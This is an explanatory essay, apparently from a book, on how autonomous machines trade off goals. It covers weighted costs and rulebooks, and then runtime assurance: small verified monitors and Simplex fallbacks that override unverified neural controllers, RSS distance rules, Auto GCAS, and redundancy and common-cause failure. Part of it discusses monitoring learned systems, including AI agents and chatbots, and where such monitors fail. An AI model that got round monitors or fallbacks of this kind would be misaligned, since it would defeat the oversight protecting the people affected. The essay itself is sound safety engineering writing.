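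The leaves of the tree are actions, such as "pick up the box", and conditions, such as "is the path clear?". The program repeatedly sends a signal, called a tick, down from the root. A leaf that receives the tick returns success or failure, or "running" if it is an action still under way. The two main kinds of branching node are the sequence and the fallback. A sequence goes through its children from left to right and stops at the first one that fails or is still running, so it succeeds only if they all do. A fallback also goes from left to right, but it stops at the first child that succeeds or is still running. Its children are therefore in order of priority, and some engineers call it a priority selector.

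In an example from *Behavior Trees in Robot Control Systems* (2022), the root of the tree is a sequence with two branches. The first gets the robot into a safe area, and the second takes an object to its goal. Each tick, or pass through the tree, reaches the second branch only if the first has succeeded. If someone pushes the robot out of the safe area halfway through a delivery, the next tick should therefore send it back to safety before it continues.

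Whether this happens depends on how the software runs a sequence. In the pseudocode of *Behavior Trees in Robotics and AI* (2017), a sequence starts again from its first child at every tick. In *Adaptive Manipulation using Behavior Trees* (2024), an ordinary sequence returns directly to the child that was running, and only a "reactive" sequence checks the earlier ones again. With the 2024 paper's ordinary sequence, the robot would continue its delivery while outside the safe area. An engineer could therefore change the robot's priorities by accident when moving the tree to another software library.

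Trees are fairly easy to read, but their conditions give only yes or no. A condition that requires 1.5 metres of clearance fails the same way at 1.49 metres as at 10 centimetres. To choose between a slightly bad option and a very bad one, the machine needs to measure how bad each one is.

### Weighted costs

With weighted penalties, the designer assigns a weight to each way of falling short of a goal. For each option, the planner multiplies the size of each shortfall by its weight and adds the results, then selects the option with the lowest total.

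Suppose a lorry blocks the lane and the car has three options. It can wait, which it expects to take 120 seconds. It can cross a solid line into the empty opposite lane, which would delay it by 5 seconds. Or it can stay on its own side and squeeze past a cyclist, which would also delay it by 5 seconds but bring it 0.4 metres closer to the cyclist than it should be. The designers set a penalty of 100 points for each metre of missing clearance, 20 for crossing a solid line and 0.5 for each second of delay.

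| Option | Missing clearance | Lines crossed | Delay | Total, line at 20 | Total, line at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 m | 0 | 120 s | 60 | 60 |
| Cross the line | 0 m | 1 | 5 s | **22.5** | 82.5 |
| Squeeze past the cyclist | 0.4 m | 0 | 5 s | 42.5 | **42.5** |

With these penalties, the car crosses the line, as most human drivers probably would. But suppose the police complain about driverless cars crossing solid lines, and an engineer raises the penalty for crossing from 20 to 80. The car now squeezes past the cyclist. The engineer only meant to make the car more law-abiding and did not change the penalty for passing too close.

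This happens because the penalties work as exchange rates. At 20 points, crossing a line is as bad as 40 seconds of delay or 0.2 metres of missing clearance. At 80 points, it is as bad as 160 seconds or 0.8 metres. Once the penalty for crossing the line passes 40 points, the car stays inside the line and passes too close to the cyclist. To protect the cyclist again, the engineer would also have to raise the penalty for missing clearance above about 144 points per metre, and the car would then wait. Each change can also alter the car's choices in other scenes, and with dozens of penalties it would be very hard to predict every effect without running the software on many scenes.

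An important advantage of weighted costs is that the car's behaviour depends on how much is at stake. With the original weights, the car waits if it expects the lorry to move within 45 seconds, and otherwise goes round it. The designers did not need to write a separate rule for short stops.

### Strict priority orders

Perhaps some goals should not be traded away for any gain in others. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the driverless-car company nuTonomy ranked its goals instead. In the paper, a rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, which is zero if the outcome fully complies and higher for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of these rules with an order of priority.

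The method treats outcome *x* as at least as good as outcome *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-ranked rule that *x* violates less. If the rules form a single line from most to least important, the planner compares the outcomes on the top rule and moves to the next rule only if they tie, as in alphabetical order.

In the lorry example, the planner ranks clearance first, the lane rule second and delay third. It rejects squeezing past the cyclist because only that option violates the clearance rule. Of the two remaining options, crossing the line violates the lane rule and waiting doesn't, so the car waits. The planner never considers the length of the delay. If the lorry is still there after 120 seconds, the planner makes the same comparison with the same result, so the car could wait indefinitely.

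Censi and colleagues avoid this in a very similar example, with a parked vehicle instead of the lorry, by adding a top-ranked rule against remaining blocked. The car must then pass, and the order of the remaining rules determines how. Their planner crossed the lane boundary when they ranked clearance above lane-keeping, but stayed in its lane and passed too close to the parked vehicle when they reversed the order. The second order would be dangerous if that vehicle were a cyclist. Even under the first, the car would pass too close to the cyclist if the street left no other way through, because the rule against remaining blocked outranks clearance.

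A more careful rulebook could include a rule against delays of more than 60 seconds and rank it below clearance but above the lane rule. The car would then wait out a short stop, cross the line if the stop is long, and never squeeze past the cyclist to save time. This is better than the simple ranking or the weights in the table. However, somebody still has to choose the 60-second limit and decide how much clearance is enough. The clearance figure matters a great deal in a strict ranking, because one centimetre too little outweighs an hour of delay.

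A rulebook doesn't rule out any option completely, since a car may face a situation where every outcome is bad. Censi and colleagues therefore prefer to measure how serious a violation is. If a rule only records whether the car exceeded the speed limit, the car has no reason to slow down once it has done so, so they would measure how long it was speeding and by how much. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy transferred to the person, so that a car that can't avoid a collision will at least brake as hard as possible.

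One of their experiments tests the planner in such a situation. Two vehicles suddenly appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and move slowly towards the car. The car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second and may brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needs almost 13 metres to stop. If the rulebook ranks all collisions equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to brake and it hits the vehicle there at a lower speed. If the rulebook ranks collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side at a higher speed, because that collision would be the other vehicle's fault.

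### Who supplies the judgement

In the lorry example, the car's sensors, forecasts and arithmetic were the same each time, but it crossed the line, squeezed past the cyclist or waited depending on the weights and rankings. A more intelligent planner might find a fourth option, such as turning round and taking another street, which would be a real gain. But it could not calculate how much of a cyclist's safety margin is worth two minutes of a passenger's time, a judgement that came from whoever set the weights.

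Censi and colleagues accept this, and argue that engineers should not make the important choices. In their view, the priorities that concern safety and liability belong in national and global regulations, after an informed public debate, while manufacturers can settle the details. They consider every priority between groups of rules open to debate, except that the safety of people comes first.

An explicit list of priorities also helps when something goes wrong. Sifakis points out that when an agent runs a red light, one has to determine whether it did so out of ignorance of the rule or because it gave priority to something else. Investigators could find out by looking at the scores in a rulebook. This would be much harder with a purely end-to-end network, which has no separate list to inspect.

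### An aircraft that selects its own airport

Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for small aircraft, has already made such choices outside the laboratory. The US Federal Aviation Administration first approved it for an aircraft in 2020. A passenger can start it by pressing a button, and it can also start automatically if the pilot appears incapacitated. According to Garmin, the software then selects an airport, taking into account fuel, weather, terrain, wind and runway length. Some of these must act as strict limits, since a runway that is too short is unusable however close it is. Others can be traded off, for example by accepting a longer flight to reach better weather.

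The system sends an emergency code and announces over the radio, in a synthetic voice, where it will land, while the cabin screens show the passengers what is happening. It flies the approach, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engine. It does not follow spoken instructions from air traffic controllers, so they keep other aircraft out of its way.

On 20 December 2025, a Beechcraft King Air landed under Autoland's control at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Garmin confirmed that this was the first landing Autoland had completed in a real emergency. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft had lost cabin pressure and the system had engaged automatically. The two pilots, alone on board, had put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system on. Autoland still broadcast an automated radio message that the pilot was incapacitated. The error did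 no harm, but it is typical of a narrow system, whose designers had provided a standard message for the emergency they expected.

One landing is very little evidence of reliability, and the accounts come mainly from companies with an interest in the system. Autoland is still a good example of what a fixed list of priorities can achieve when people agree about them. In an emergency, hardly anybody cares about the original destination, the cost of fuel or a bumpy ride, so almost no other goals compete with a safe landing.

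### The objection from the stop sign

Everyday work is less simple. Harel and colleagues describe a factory vehicle with a very urgent delivery, whose owner would like it to roll carefully past a stop sign, though its manufacturer has forbidden this. The example is part of their broader doubt that the people with a stake in such a system can prescribe in advance what it should do in each case. They find it often almost impossible to say what the system should do even in a single situation, and even in ordinary language.

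One reason is that people don't know all their own goals until they see them violated. Harel and colleagues mention that a factory vehicle or a golf cart may repeat its path so precisely that it wears a track in the floor or the grass. Nobody would have thought to forbid this, but people who notice the track may want the vehicle to vary its route. Another reason is that the words people use to describe a trade-off are often too vague to settle it. A human driver who hears that a delivery is "very urgent" can find out whether the package contains an antidote for an injured worker or paint for a job that is running late. The factory could attach an urgency level to every order, but if a high level meant faster delivery, people would soon put it on everything, and the factory would need another rule about who may use it.

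The conflict between the owner and the manufacturer is a different sort of problem, because they have not agreed on whose policy counts. A rulebook can represent either one. The owner would rank urgent deliveries above obeying the stop sign and below avoiding collisions, and the manufacturer would rank the stop sign above deliveries. A highly intelligent human driver would face the same two instructions, and would still have to consider who was in charge and who would be liable for an accident.

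So the objection is partly that people don't foresee every case and partly that they dispute who has the authority to decide. General intelligence might help with unforeseen cases, because an intelligent machine could work out what people would have wanted, but it does much less to settle the dispute over authority.

### Learning, negotiating and asking

Designers could have the machine learn trade-offs from people instead of writing them all down. Censi and colleagues would let a system learn some of its rules from recorded behaviour, along with some of the priorities between rules that don't concern safety. They suggest learning the minimum clearance from obstacles, so that a car adapts to the local driving culture. They argue that this can't compromise safety, even with malicious data, as long as the safety rules keep the highest priority.

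That guarantee covers only the rules at the top. If drivers in a city habitually pass cyclists too closely, a car that learns its clearance from them will do the same, without violating any higher rule until it hits someone. A recorded choice also puts only an upper or lower limit on a penalty. Suppose a human driver meets the lorry and crosses the line. If the other penalties in the table are right, we can infer only that the driver's penalty for crossing is below 40. Many more choices would narrow the range, but recordings seldom contain the conflicts that matter most, such as those between a serious injury and a serious breach of the law. And a vehicle that learned from both the factory owner and the manufacturer might end up with a compromise that neither would accept.

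Harel and colleagues suggest starting with weights, priorities and constraints between goals, observing the system in operation, and letting the components responsible for different goals negotiate with each other. Negotiation could reveal that the goals don't really conflict. For example, a full stop at a factory junction takes a few seconds. If the component responsible for deliveries can recover those seconds by choosing a shorter route, the vehicle can obey the stop sign and still arrive on time.

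When no such solution exists, the components need another way to decide. If they bid against each other, their bids must be put on a common scale, and setting that scale amounts to assigning weights to their goals. If one component can veto the others, the designer has given it strict priority. Negotiation therefore improves the search for a compromise, but the designer still determines what happens when the search fails.

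The machine could also ask a person. This works well for the car behind the lorry, because waiting is safe and asking only delays the car. A remote operator could check the camera images to make sure the opposite lane is empty, then allow the car to cross the line. Asking at the junction works badly for the factory vehicle, because it will already have stopped at the sign by the time somebody replies, and permission to ignore the sign will then be of little use. The vehicle would have to ask before setting off, when a person can consider the contents of the package and take responsibility for the decision.

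A machine must also detect that it needs help before it can ask for it. Brooks's check for idleness is enough for a robot or a car that has come to a standstill. It would not help a car that is squeezing past a cyclist because somebody raised the penalty for crossing a line, since the car's software would detect nothing wrong. Harel and colleagues leave open the question of when a system should stop adapting by itself and call on people, and say that it needs much more research.

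### How far fixed priorities can go

The number of rules does not seem to be the main obstacle. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 in a limited operating domain. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. That makes almost 20,000 pairs, far too many to rank one by one, but the team would sort the rules into about a dozen groups and rank the groups. A committee could plausibly debate a list that short. However, the estimate comes from a company that was building such cars, and it covers only traffic rules, not the owner's deadlines or the worn grass.

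Revising the list is harder than writing it. Censi and colleagues show that a new rule is certain to preserve all the existing preferences only if it goes at the bottom. A safety rule will usually belong near the top, where it may reverse choices that engineers have already tested. They then have to retest the car's behaviour, including in situations that seem unrelated to the new rule.

Within these limits, a narrow machine can pursue several goals together, drop one when a more important one requires it, accept a small loss on one to avoid a large loss on another, and call for help when it gets stuck. That may well be enough for a taxi in a known district or an aircraft in an emergency, where people broadly agree on the priorities and a safe default exists. But none of the four methods enables a machine to recognise that the priorities themselves are wrong. After an hour stuck behind the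 lorry, a person would conclude that the rule about solid lines was not meant for this situation, while a car with a strict ranking would go on waiting unless its designers had thought of long delays. Designers cannot think of everything that might happen on a road.

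## How a small verified part can keep a larger unverified one safe

Designers who cannot foresee every situation may still be able to rule out some of the worst outcomes. Engineers do this with runtime assurance, which leaves unverified the complicated part of a machine, such as the trained network that drives a car, and adds a much smaller part that they can verify. The small part monitors the machine as it runs and takes control just before the machine would break a safety limit.

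Road testing alone could hardly prove that the complicated part is safe enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) add in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* that engineers would have to restart the testing whenever they changed the planning software. With runtime assurance, they mainly have to verify the small part. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this verification does not get harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes.

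### From the unverified controller to the fallback and back

Suppose that a trained network is driving a car towards a wall. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The network proposes a command, such as keeping the present speed.
2. The monitor calculates whether the car could still stop before the wall if it carried out this command until the next check.
3. If the car could still stop, the command goes to the motor and brakes unchanged.
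4. If it could not, a switch discards the command and gives control to the fallback controller, which brakes at a fixed rate until the car stands still.
5. The switch returns control to the network once the car meets a condition that the designers have chosen.

Designers need to choose the condition in the last step carefully. If the network regains control as soon as the car is back within the limit, the car may alternate between braking and accelerating, which wears out parts and is unpleasant for passengers. Designers can instead keep the fallback in control until the car has stopped or a person has looked into the problem.

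The switching rule matters most. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall yet, but no controller could prevent a crash. They distinguish the allowed states, in which the car has not hit the wall, from a smaller set of safe states, from which it can still avoid doing so. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs 50 metres to stop, so the switch must act while the wall is still farther away than that.

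Engineers have to prove that the fallback can keep the system safe whatever state the system is in when the switch occurs. To do this, they need a set of allowed states that the system never leaves while the fallback is in control. They also have to prove that no command from the unverified controller can take the system out of this set between two checks. Neither proof depends on how the unverified controller works, so the guarantee would hold even if it produced commands at random.

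For simple machines, engineers can calculate the safe set in advance. For complicated ones this is often impractical, so the computer simulates the fallback manoeuvre during operation and checks that it stays within the limits and ends somewhere safe. The longer the manoeuvre, the less accurate the simulation is likely to be. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that such checks can replace the advance proof that the fallback controller is safe. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

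### The Simplex architecture

Many of these designs build on Simplex, a software architecture for process control that *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about 20 years earlier. *Certified Control* (2021) describes it as two control systems that run in parallel, one developed meticulously with conservative technology and another that may be more complex and include neural networks. The machine switches to the conservative system at the boundary of the "recovery region", the set of states from which that system can always recover.

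Accounts differ on what Simplex does next. Sifakis and Harel write that it directs the system to a fail-safe state and shuts it down. They treat runtime assurance as an extension, in which a trusted system provides a minimal service until the untrusted one recovers. Hobbs and colleagues, like *Certified Control*, describe Simplex itself as passing control to a working backup controller. An aircraft in flight needs that backup because it can't safely shut down.

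A weak fallback limits what the whole machine can do. If the fallback can only brake gently, the monitor has to intervene far from every obstacle, and the machine seldom benefits from the network's skill. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this by giving a mobile robot several fallback controllers and switching between them, which enlarges the region where the unverified controller may operate. The robot stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults.

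Researchers still regard Simplex as a practical second-best to complete verification, which remains infeasible for realistic learned systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) therefore uses Simplex as the basis for protecting these systems while they run.

### A safe distance from the car in front

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules developed at Mobileye, applies the same reasoning to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based the rules on the legal duty to take reasonable care. They accept that no car can be absolutely safe, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway cannot stop them all from hitting it. They aim instead for a car that never causes an accident and can compensate for other drivers' reasonable mistakes.

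The simplest of their rules is not to hit another car from behind. To find how much distance this requires, they consider the worst case that a careful driver should expect, in which the car in front suddenly brakes hard while the car behind is still accelerating. The calculation uses six quantities:

- *v* is the speed of the car behind, and *w* the speed of the car in front.
- ρ is the response time of the car behind.
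- *a* is the most that the car behind might accelerate during the response time.
- *b* is the least that it will brake afterwards.
- *c* is the most that the car in front might brake, which is more than *b*.

The car in front travels *w*²/(2*c*) before it stops. During the response time, the car behind travels *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of *v* + ρ*a*. It then brakes, and needs another (*v* + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The initial gap must make up the difference between the two cars' stopping distances, so the smallest safe distance is

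*d* = max(0, *v*ρ + *a*ρ²/2 + (*v* + ρ*a*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*c*)).

The formula uses only the positions where the cars stop, but it also rules out an earlier collision. The car in front brakes harder, so once the two speeds are equal, it is the slower car from then on, and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. The maximum with zero covers cases where the car in front is so much faster that the rest of the formula is negative.

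Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, *a* = 3, *b* = 4 and *c* = 8 metres per second squared. The car behind covers 10.4 metres during its response time and reaches 21.5 metres per second. It then needs 57.8 metres to stop, while the car in front stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres.

If one of the braking assumptions is wrong, a car that kept exactly this distance may crash:

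| What happens | Distance needed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| Both cars brake as assumed | 43 m | No collision |
| The car in front brakes at 10 instead of 8 | 48 m | 23 km/h |
| The car behind brakes at only 3 instead of 4 | 62 m | 39 km/h |
| The car in front stops dead, for example against a lorry | 68 m | 51 km/h |

The manufacturer can measure the brakes of its own car and set *b* lower for wet or icy roads, but it cannot measure the brakes of every car that might be in front. Setting *c* very high would cover almost all of them. However, the car would then have to leave as much room as if the car ahead stood still, and such long gaps would hold up traffic. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set reasonable values. The mathematics cannot determine how much risk is reasonable, just as it cannot determine the priorities in a rulebook.

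The formula serves as a switching rule. When the gap falls below *d*, the car may continue for the response time, as long as it accelerates by no more than *a*. It must then brake by at least *b* until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The proof takes dangerous moments one at a time. Each begins with a gap just large enough for this response to succeed, so the car gets through it without a collision and is ready for the next. If several cars are nearby, the computer calculates how much the car may accelerate given each one separately and applies the strictest limit, so it need not analyse them all together.

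In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), computer scientists used a theorem-proving program to confirm that cars following the rule do not collide, though the proof covers only movement along the lane. They also translated their model into code in a way that preserves the proof, so they could compare it with simulated driving and report any disagreements.

### A last-moment rescue from the ground

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used this method since 2014, with a human pilot in place of the unverified controller. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it began to recover now, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain plus a safety margin. The system intervenes only when the path reaches that margin. It then rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and returns control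 as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the ground. The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance and pilots already knew from their training.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, while his instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times to recover. The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) began the recovery at about the moment of the third call, and the F-16 levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

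Auto GCAS's designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. They had good reason for this order. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998) reported that pilots quickly learned to ignore earlier warning systems, or switched them off, because of false alarms. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off too.

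The designers needed a precise definition of a false alarm, so in a 1995 study they had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, they decided that an activation is not a false alarm if it comes less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still avoid the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. This limits how early the system may act. Acting earlier would leave more room for error, but it would also give pilots more reason to switch the system off.

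Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, an undated page from one of the system's developers, reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots, the highest published count. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, probably because it is older. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (May 2026) reported that the system was still being expanded but gave no new total. These numbers are small, but each rescue is strong evidence, because an aircraft diving at the ground with an unconscious pilot has little other chance of recovering. The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, but confirming that figure would require a count of failures as well as rescues.

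Moving the system to light aircraft has proved harder. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports that a version developed by NASA prevented a collision in 98.5 per cent of more than 60,000 simulated conditions. When run on records of over 8,000 real flights, however, it would have intervened unnecessarily in more than 30 per cent of them, mostly near airports. A pilot who is landing flies towards the ground on purpose, and the flight path alone does not distinguish this from a crash. Some of the false activations came from practice landings, and at least one from an error in the recorded altitude. *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few nuisance activations in flight tests of a related NASA system, but those tests lasted only 61 hours. It is evidently harder to define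 when an aircraft needs a recovery manoeuvre than to verify the manoeuvre itself.

### Proofs that assume the learned parts are correct

Auto GCAS gets its information mainly from navigation instruments and a stored map. But a driverless car has to rely on trained networks to measure the gap to the car in front, so engineers can prove that it keeps a safe distance only by assuming the measurement is right. Such a proof is an example of relative verification, which Sifakis and Harel consider the best kind of proof available for a system that contains both conventional and learned parts.

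Engineers first have to define what it means for a learned part to be correct. Suppose it must measure the gap to within 2 metres and the speed of the car in front to within 1 metre per second. They can then design the monitor for the worst errors within these limits. In the example above, the monitor would have to calculate the safe distance as if the car in front were travelling at only 19 metres per second, then add 2 metres. This raises the safe distance from 43 to about 48 metres, and the proof now covers every measurement within the limits.

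The proof does not show how often perception errors exceed the limits. If tests found that this happened once in 10,000 hours, engineers could conclude only that the car would fail from this cause at most once in 10,000 hours. That upper bound is 10,000 times the rate Sifakis demands for safety-critical tasks. The true rate would be lower, since a large error does harm only if the car in front also brakes hard then, but engineers would need further evidence to show how much lower.

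Relative verification is still useful because it replaces the vague question of whether the car drives safely with one that testers can answer by comparing the perception system's output with accurately labeled recordings. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that about 100,000 hours of recordings would be enough to meet their target of one fatality per billion hours of driving, if the car has separate sensing systems that fail independently. Engineers can also combine conditional proofs with runtime assurance. In *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*, each component has a contract for what it must achieve as long as its surroundings meet certain assumptions, and the switching rules enforce the contracts during operation.

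### When the monitor receives bad information

A monitor cannot protect a pedestrian whom perception has failed to detect. It will also approve a gap that is too short if perception overestimates the speed of the car in front. In the example, an overestimate of 2 metres per second reduces the calculated safe distance from 43 to 38 metres. Errors can also cause needless interventions. Sifakis and Harel mention an autopilot that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, and a monitor with the same information might have braked for it.

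Supporters of runtime assurance can reply that the monitor needs much less information than the network that drives. It has to detect that something solid is ahead, how far away it is and how fast it is moving, but not whether it is a pram or a shopping trolley. A separate, simpler detector can supply this information. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to perception and lets the learned and safety-critical parts cooperate. If the two parts use different sensors or algorithms, they are less likely to miss the same object, although a common cause such as heavy fog may still affect both.

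A monitor can also check its own inputs. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *gcas introduction*, a ground-collision system switches itself off if it cannot verify its orientation sensors, so that it does not pull the aircraft into the ground by mistake. Switching off is sensible when a pilot is flying, but a driverless car has nobody to take over, so its monitor would have to slow the car down instead.

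These replies are fairly convincing for solid objects in plain view, but much less so for dangers that depend on what a scene means. A detector of solid objects would detect a police officer at the roadside, but it wouldn't recognize that the officer's raised hand means the road is closed.

### Machines that cannot simply stop

Runtime assurance seems to require a safe state for the machine to retreat to, and some machines have no obvious one. An aeroplane, for example, cannot stop in mid-air. A car can stop almost anywhere, but it should not stop on a railway crossing, and driverless cars have sometimes done harm by stopping in the wrong place.

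The proof requires only a behaviour that the machine can continue safely, so the machine does not have to stop. Hobbs and colleagues give the examples of an aeroplane circling in clear air and a spacecraft orbiting its target at a safe distance, where it needs no thrust to stay. The aeroplane will eventually run out of fuel, so its fallback must also include a landing, which Garmin Autoland can perform without a pilot.

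For a car, the monitor can often prevent the problem by acting earlier. It can keep the car off the railway crossing until there is room on the far side, and forbid overtaking unless the car will be able to either finish or drop back at every moment. The car will miss some opportunities that a bold human driver would take. But this works only for places and manoeuvres that the designers have identified as dangerous. If they forgot railway crossings, the fallback would work as they had proved and still stop the car on the tracks.

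### Harms without a formula

A monitor compares measurements with a limit, which suits distance, speed and altitude, but nobody has a comparable formula for bad advice. No measurable quantity crosses a limit before a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a medicine or talks someone into a ruinous investment, and the same sentence may be good advice for one person and dangerous for another. The monitor would also have no obvious fallback, since refusing to answer can do harm too. Developers can train a second model to screen the first one's answers, and it may well catch many bad ones, but it is as unverified as the first.

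The best reply is to limit what the system can do rather than judge what it writes. Sifakis gives keeping a bank balance positive as an example of a goal that must always hold. If an AI agent pays bills, a few lines of verified software could enforce this goal by blocking any payment that would overdraw the account. Other simple rules could cap the size of payments or require a person to approve new recipients. These rules can limit how much money a mistake loses, but they would not block a small payment to an approved recipient for something the owner never ordered.

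## How failures of separate parts add up

A payment limit caps the cost of an AI agent's mistakes but does not make them rarer. Even a simple errand takes several steps, and each can go wrong. Sifakis describes a telephone customer who asks his provider to check whether his video ringtone is active, switch it on if it isn't, and set a particular tune. The software must work out what he wants, find his record, check the service and change the settings. This involves translating his words into database queries, which Sifakis says language models generally do with less than 90 per cent accuracy. If a job takes ten queries and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of success, the whole job has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, chance of success.

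Software that handled one such job an hour would fail about 65 million times as often as the 10⁻⁸ failures per hour that Sifakis demands for safety-critical tasks. A ringtone doesn't need to be that reliable. But if a safety-critical task depended on ten parts and failed whenever one of them did, each part could fail only about once in a billion hours to meet that limit.

This arithmetic assumes that every error ruins the job, but not every driving error causes a crash. A car that makes a decision every tenth of a second makes 36,000 an hour. If a single bad decision always caused a crash, the car could be allowed only one in 3.6 trillion. But a car that overlooks a child in one camera image gets another image a tenth of a second later. The dangerous errors are those that persist from cycle to cycle, for instance because the child is wearing a costume unlike anything in the training data.

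The arithmetic also holds only if the steps fail independently. If all ten queries tend to fail for the same customers, because their names are misspelled in the database, the failures fall on fewer jobs and the success rate could be as high as 90 per cent. Shared causes of failure therefore help a chain of steps, but they make a backup less useful because it tends to fail at the same time as the part it backs up.

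### Backups that fail together

Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one in 10,000. The car overlooks a pedestrian only if both channels do. If they fail independently, this happens once in 10,000 × 10,000 cases, or once in 100 million.

Suppose that 1 per cent of each channel's failures have a cause that also disables the other channel, such as a power cut or thick fog. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Each channel fails in one in 10,000 cases, so the shared causes alone make both fail in one in a million, which is a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

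Beyond a certain point, engineers gain more by looking for shared causes of failure than by improving each channel. If they make each channel in a pair ten times more reliable but the shared fraction of failures stays at 1 per cent, the pair becomes only about ten times more reliable, instead of a hundred. A third channel hardly helps if the same causes disable it too.

Mobileye uses this arithmetic to argue for separate camera and radar-lidar channels, because different sensors fail for different physical reasons. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting radar, while radar may register a small metal object as an obstacle when a camera can show that it is harmless. The company also argues that separation makes testing more practical, because showing that each channel rarely fails takes far less driving than showing that both almost never fail together.

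Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for some dependence between the channels. They assume that the probability of a joint failure is at most *c* × *p*₁ × *p*₂, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the failure rates of the two channels and *c* measures how far they depend on each other. Independent channels have a *c* of 1. In the example with 1 per cent shared causes, *c* is about 100. But engineers have to measure *c*, and the direct way is to count joint failures. If these happen once in a million hours, testers need several million hours to count even a few, and the channels were separated to avoid such long tests. Engineers can find shared causes sooner by deliberately testing in fog, glare and heavy rain, but only the causes they have thought of.

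Two channels that use different sensors can still fail for the same reason. One company may train both on recordings from the same streets, with the same definition of a pedestrian, and both may pass their results to the same planner. A wrong assumption in the planner can then cause a failure even when both channels detect the pedestrian correctly.

A second channel can also make false alarms more common. If the car brakes whenever either channel reports an obstacle, and each channel raises one false alarm in 1,000 hours, the car will brake needlessly about once in 500 hours. If it brakes only when both report an obstacle, false alarms become rare, but the car misses every pedestrian that either channel misses. A majority vote among three channels can reduce both kinds of error, again if their failures are mostly separate.

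### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software has no equivalent of swapping a camera for a radar, so engineers in the 1970s and 1980s hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently. The computer would run all the versions and take the majority answer. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*.

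Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each version passed an acceptance test of 200 cases, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs.

The individual programs were very good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 130 such cases would be expected if the programs had failed independently. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

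The programmers had not copied from each other, but some had made the same natural mistake, such as comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results on a computer because it rounds numbers. Other mistakes were different but occurred on the same inputs, such as three points on a straight line, because those inputs were hard even for competent programmers.

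Voting still cut the failure rate by a factor of about 19. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single version failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while at least two members of a randomly chosen trio failed together on about 37. If the failures had been independent, the improvement would have been more than 600-fold. The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers, so the exact factor has little bearing on a modern car. Even so, the result means that anyone who multiplies two failure rates together needs to show that the failures are independent.

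### Voting on every step

A long job can fail because of a single failed step, but voting among repeated attempts can make it more reliable. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. Running the whole job three times and taking a majority would not help, because all three runs would almost certainly fail.

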